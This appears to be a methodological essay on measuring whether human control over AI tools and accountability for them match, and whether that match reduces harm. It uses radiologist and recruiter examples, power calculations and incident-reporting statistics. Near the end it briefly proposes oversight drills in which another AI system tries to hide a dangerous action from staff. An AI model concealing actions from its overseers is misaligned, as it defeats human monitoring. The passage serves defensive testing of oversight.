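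Testing control directly would be better. Researchers could ask a radiologist to predict the tool's results on new scans, pay her to find errors they had planted, and check whether her override changes the patient's record. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving simulator study that combined observations of drivers' behaviour with questions about their experience. In every automated drive, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to intervene. Afterwards, drivers rated how much control and responsibility they had felt. The study had only 24 participants, and George and colleagues treat it as a trial of the method.

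Researchers could also measure both whether people feel accountable and whether they are in fact held to account. *A validated measurement for felt relational accountability* (2021) offers a questionnaire, tested on Dutch public employees, about whether people see those they answer to as legitimate and expert. Researchers have not settled what felt accountability consists of. The scale in *Individual Accountability in Organizations* (2018) has three factors, while one by Han and Perry, which *Adaptation of Employee Accountability Scale into Turkish* translates, has five. To check whether the radiologist is in fact held to account, researchers could record whether she has a forum to answer to, how often it questions her, and whether its judgement has ever had consequences.

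Researchers also need to measure control and accountability in the same units to tell whether they match. Three minutes per scan can't be compared directly with one interview a month. One solution is to list the ways the tool can fail and score both as shares of that list. Control, C, would be the share of failures that the radiologist can prevent when she is tested and trying hard. Accountability, A, would be the share for which someone would question her. If she can prevent 30% of the failures and would be questioned about 90%, the gap is 0.6.

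### What each reading predicts

With such scores from many workplaces, researchers could estimate this equation:

H = b₀ + b₁C + b₂A + b₃(C × A) + b₄|C − A| + e

H is harm per 1,000 decisions, e is everything the equation leaves out, and researchers estimate each b from the data. According to the match reading of alignment, harm comes from the gap between control and accountability, while the product reading holds that each is of little use without the other. In their strict forms, the two readings predict different values for the b coefficients. A simpler rival theory is that control and accountability each help separately.

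| | b₁ (control) | b₂ (accountability) | b₃ (product) | b₄ (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match reading | 0 | 0 | 0 | Positive |
| Product reading | 0 | 0 | Negative | 0 |
| Separate effects | Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

If the rival theory is right, organizations should still give people control and hold them accountable, but they have no special reason to align the two.

Researchers need at least three levels each of control (C) and accountability (A) to estimate all four coefficients. If they record each only as low (0) or high (1), the gap |C − A| always equals C + A − 2(C × A), so they cannot separate the effect of the gap from the effects of C, A and C × A.

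Even good estimates could mislead, because organizations do not assign accountability at random. A hospital may impose the strictest accountability where its tool is most dangerous, which would make accountability appear to cause harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a formula for calculating how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result completely. For a harm ratio R, the formula is R + √(R(R − 1)). If hospitals with a mismatch miss twice as many tumours as others, the hidden factor would have to raise both the chance of a mismatch and the chance of a missed tumour about 3.4-fold.

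The equation also treats each person as working alone. An engineer may catch failures that a radiologist cannot, so researchers should score whoever is best placed to prevent each kind of failure, wherever they work in the supply chain.

### A two-by-two experiment

Random assignment removes the problem of hidden factors. In one possible experiment, recruiters check a hiring tool's ratings against the applicants' documents and mark any rating they think is wrong. For a random half of the recruiters, a mark changes the decision. The others know that the rating will stand whatever they mark. Half of each group also learn beforehand that they will have to justify their checking to someone whose views they don't know. All the recruiters know that the researchers will see their answers, so being watched cannot explain any difference between the groups.

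The researchers should count every error that people mark, even if marking it has no effect. If they counted only corrected errors, people without override power would score zero no matter how carefully they looked, so the test's design would guarantee a result that favors the product reading.

Suppose each person faces one wrong rating among several correct ones, with these invented results:

| Share of errors caught | No duty to justify | Duty to justify |
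|---|---|---|
| No override power | 50% | 55% |
| Override power | 55% | 70% |

The duty to justify adds 5 points for people without override power and 15 points for people with it. The 10-point difference between these effects is the interaction that the product reading predicts. The match reading predicts that people with neither power nor duty will do as well as people with both, but here they do 20 points worse.

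An interaction is hard to detect because it combines the random error of all four groups. For one judgement per person, the variance in a group with catch rate p is p(1 − p). The four variances are 0.25, 0.2475, 0.2475 and 0.21, which add up to 0.955. With n people per group, the standard error of the interaction is √(0.955/n). Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, which requires the effect to be 2.8 standard errors:

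n = 2.8² × 0.955 / 0.10² ≈ 750

The experiment therefore needs about 750 people per group, or 3,000 in total. About 90 per group would be enough to show that people with both power and duty catch more errors than people with neither, but that comparison can't show whether the effects of power and duty multiply or simply add up.

Most existing experiments are much smaller. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The studies averaged about 309 participants, and 20 of the 22 used novices. A study that split 309 people into four groups and collected one judgement per person would detect a 10-point interaction only about one time in seven.

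More judgements per person would help, but they would add less information than judgements from new people, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. If each recruiter faced ten wrong ratings and the correlation between each recruiter's results were 0.2, researchers would need about 210 people per group. But recruiters who saw ten errors in a short session would learn to expect errors. If only 5% of ratings were wrong, as might happen in a good product, each recruiter would have to check 200 applications to see ten wrong ratings.

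The researchers should also count correct ratings that people reject, since someone who rejected every rating would catch every error. Raees and Papangelis describe two more precise measures, which require people to decide both before and after they see the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. If a recruiter is right at first in 20 cases where the tool is wrong, and keeps her answer in 8 of them, her relative self-reliance is 40%. However, asking for a first decision may make people more careful, and recruiters at work often see the software's rating first.

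This design varies only one part of control, the power to change the result. A second experiment could give everyone that power and vary whether they can see the applicants' documents.

### What vignette studies measure

Many experiments on AI and accountability use vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary situations that participants read and judge. These studies are cheap, and researchers can vary several features at once. But they mostly measure participants' opinions of an arrangement, which can be favorable even if the arrangement is unsafe.

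Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, varied who gives an account of a public AI system and who receives it, with three options for each. Participants thought it more legitimate for the officials who operate the system to give the account than for its developers to do so. They also preferred that citizens, rather than political leaders or experts, have the right to demand one. Grote and colleagues would make developers answer for highly autonomous systems, so the public may see that part of their scheme as less legitimate. But the experiment did not test whether holding officials or developers accountable would prevent more errors.

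Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked people in Britain about AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Both fell sharply when the descriptions stressed that officials could not assess or reverse the use of AI, or that citizens could not contest its decisions. The study measured how much control citizens felt they had over government, not whether officials could correct a wrong tax bill.

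Other studies measure blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) examines whether people judge a human's responsibility differently when the other team member is an AI system. In one experiment, 602 people read about a team that either falsified financial information or made a minor filing error. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues comes closer to testing the theory, because it recorded people's decisions as well as their sense of responsibility.

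Researchers could still use a vignette study to find a person or group that recruiters would take seriously, since people tend to think harder when they respect whoever they must answer to. The main experiment would then test whether recruiters catch more errors when they must answer to that person or group.

### Tests inside organizations

An experiment lasting an hour or two cannot show whether recruiters keep checking after six months. A large employer could find out by randomly assigning its offices to the same four groups. Recruiters in one office talk to each other, so the number of offices would matter more than the number of recruiters.

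Random audits are another option, and studies of pollution and workplace safety have shown that regulators can use them. But audits uncover harm that would otherwise have stayed hidden, so audited offices may look worse just because someone checked. Researchers could avoid this by sending every office the same invented applications, some designed to cause software errors, and comparing how many wrong rejections audited and unaudited offices let through.

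Organizations often introduce changes in stages, which allows a comparison without an experiment. Change.org, for example, gave its AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before giving it to users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared how petitions changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences.

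A hospital group could do the same with a rule requiring radiologists to explain a random sample of their readings. Suppose missed tumours fall from 4.0 to 3.0 per 1,000 scans at the hospitals that start first, and from 4.0 to 3.6 at the hospitals still waiting. The estimated effect is a reduction of 0.6 per 1,000 scans, because the waiting hospitals improved by 0.4 without the rule. This assumes that both sets of hospitals would otherwise have improved equally. The assumption fails if the most enthusiastic hospitals volunteer to go first, so the hospital group should draw lots to decide the order.

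AI companies could also run such experiments. A developer that tests its agents hundreds of times could randomly vary whether an employee has the authority to stop a test and whether she must later explain her decision. It could then plant a harmless warning sign, such as a fake message between agents that should be isolated, and measure how long the test continues. OpenAI's staff took weeks to understand such a sign in 2026, so there is room to respond faster. The company would have to let outsiders see the results, including bad ones.

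### Comparisons around new laws

New laws create natural experiments when they apply to some people and not others. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) studied state laws that ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections or require campaigns to disclose it. They collected websites, emails and social media posts from 12,977 American candidates and used detection software to estimate how much of the material AI had produced.

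Their results varied with the comparison. In one analysis, candidates in states with a ban used about 15% more AI content than candidates in states without a law. When a second analysis accounted for lasting differences between states and for changes from year to year, the overall difference was close to zero. Federal candidates used slightly less AI content under a state law, but Gueorguieva and colleagues warn that this does not show the laws caused it. The laws mostly target deceptive content, while the software measured all AI content, so even a law that stopped all deception might barely change the figures.

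The laws for developers of advanced AI are much harder to study. Only a handful of companies fall under them, and these companies offer the same models across the country. A model with better safeguards because of California's law is also safer in Texas, so a comparison of the two states would show no effect even if the law worked. Suppose instead that there were six developers and a law covered three of them, chosen at random. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so even if the law had no effect, the three covered companies would turn out to be the three safest one time in 20.

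Researchers sometimes compare firms just above and below a law's size threshold, or before and after each part of the law takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes both methods for India's new data protection law, which covers many firms, but hardly any AI developers are close to the revenue threshold in the American laws. The book also warns that the Indian law takes effect just as firms there adopt generative AI and agents, so researchers need to compare those firms with others that adopted the technology without being regulated. For advanced AI, the same rules cover nearly all the American companies that would make the best comparison.

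### When safer AI looks more dangerous

Researchers who study real harm often have to rely on reported incidents, and accountability can change the share of incidents that people report. Suppose a new law reduces the true number of incidents from 100 to 80 a year and raises the share that people report from 20% to 40%. Recorded incidents would rise by 60%, from 20 to 32, even though actual incidents fell by a fifth.

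Harsh penalties could appear to work even as incidents increase, if they lead companies to hide problems. For example, if incidents rose from 100 to 120 while the share reported fell from 20% to 10%, recorded incidents would drop from 20 to 12.

If researchers know only that 20% to 40% of incidents were reported in each year, 20 recorded incidents in the first year could mean 50 to 100 real ones, and 32 in the second could mean 80 to 160. The real number could have fallen from 100 to 80 or risen from 50 to 160.

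Public databases of AI incidents include a harm only if someone notices it, recognizes that AI was involved, keeps a record and tells others. A fatal crash of a self-driving car will almost certainly be listed, but a credit-scoring model that quietly disadvantages some neighbourhoods in a country where few people speak English probably won't be. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known databases. The AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor listed 9,218, mostly from news reports.

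Changes in the number of reports over time are hard to interpret too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI leads to more reports, while journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. According to the paper, the second effect is probably larger, so the databases may miss a growing share of incidents.

Companies' own reports do not fill the gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to American investors. Of the 1,901 incidents with company filings from both before and after, the companies had reported fewer than 2%. In half the cases, they had never disclosed that type of risk. They usually disclosed the relevant risk when a system failed or was attacked, but almost never when the harm fell on society at large, for example through damage to the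 news media. Researchers who relied on these filings would miss the harms for which companies are least accountable, which matter most for the theory.

One way to estimate unreported incidents is to compare two independent lists. Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 30 appear on both. The second list includes half of the incidents on the first, which suggests that its 50 incidents are about half of all incidents, for a total of about 100. But Mengesha and colleagues think the two big AI incident databases draw on many of the same sources, which would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

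Researchers also have to account for how much people use AI. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support. They estimated that this happened in 2.4 million of about 4 million conversations in 2024, and in 4 million of about 12 million in 2025. These are rough estimates that apply OpenAI's figures to other companies' products. By these estimates, the total rose by two thirds while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. Researchers should state in advance whether they expect control and accountability mechanisms to reduce harm per use or total harm, because the two can move in opposite directions.

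### Near misses and rare catastrophes

A near miss is a failure that someone catches before it does harm. Near misses are more common than accidents, and aviation has long collected confidential reports of them. But a rise in near misses can mean that fewer people are being harmed. Suppose a diagnostic tool makes 10 errors per 1,000 scans, and each error harms a patient unless a radiologist catches it. If radiologists catch 5 errors, there are 5 near misses and 5 harmed patients. If accountability makes the radiologists more careful and they catch 8, near misses rise to 8 and harmed patients fall to 2.

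*Quantifying Automation Risk* recommends measuring how often a system fails separately from how often a failure leads to harm. This helps test the theory because developers mainly influence the failure rate, while users mainly influence whether failures cause harm. The tool should make fewer than 10 errors per 1,000 scans if holding developers accountable works, and radiologists should catch a larger share of its errors if holding them accountable works. A hospital that recorded only harmed patients could not tell which rate had changed.

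Researchers can measure the catch rate most clearly by planting errors, because they then know exactly how many there were. A hospital could add old scans to the normal workload, each showing a confirmed tumour but paired with a wrong result from the tool, provided that no real patient's care depended on them.

Neither method can measure the chance of a catastrophe. Six companies that avoid one for five years provide only 30 company-years of evidence. If each company had a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would still be about a 6% chance that all six avoided one for five years. Such a short record without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence of whether the companies' control and accountability were well aligned.

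We can learn about catastrophes from smaller failures only if both have the same causes. A missed alert about a minor break-in, for example, may reveal confusion over who can stop a test. Companies can prepare staff for dangers unlike ordinary mistakes by running drills in which experts, or another AI system, try to hide a dangerous action from them. A failed drill is stronger evidence than a successful one. Employees who don't stop a fake emergency they had time to notice probably won't stop a real one, but success shows only that they can handle the kinds of attack the experts thought of.

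### Results that would count against the claim

The product reading would be less plausible if the duty to justify helped people without override power as much as people with it. In an experiment with 750 people per group, an estimated interaction of zero would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way, which would rule out the 10-point interaction but not a 5-point one. A null result from 300 people would be very weak evidence against the product reading.

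The match reading would be wrong if people with neither control nor accountability let through more harm than people with only one of them. It would also be wrong if holding people accountable for more than they control reduced harm without shifting it elsewhere. Grote and colleagues partly expect this second result, since they hope accountable developers will find ways to gain control.

Evidence that better alignment changed only what people feel and write down would count against both readings. For example, recruiters might report more control, keep fuller records and face more questions, yet let through as many wrong rejections as before. If studies large enough to detect a useful improvement found this across several kinds of work, alignment would not be reducing risk in the way the theory describes.

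Some results would limit the theory without refuting it. For example, an automated check might catch more errors than any accountable person. A defender of the theory could reply, perhaps correctly, that the check's developers control it and answer for it. But this reply is fair only if the researchers identified those developers and scored their control and accountability before the experiment began. Otherwise, a defender could nearly always find someone in the supply chain whose control and accountability seem to explain the result.

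The theory claims only that alignment makes harm less likely, so one accident at a well-aligned hospital would not refute it either, but a comparison of many hospitals could. Researchers could score each hospital's alignment in January and count missed tumours per 1,000 scans until December. The theory would be in trouble if hospitals with similar tools and patients did equally well whatever their scores, provided the study included enough hospitals to detect a real difference. Because the scores were recorded first, defenders of the theory could not explain the result by reclassifying the aligned hospitals as misaligned.
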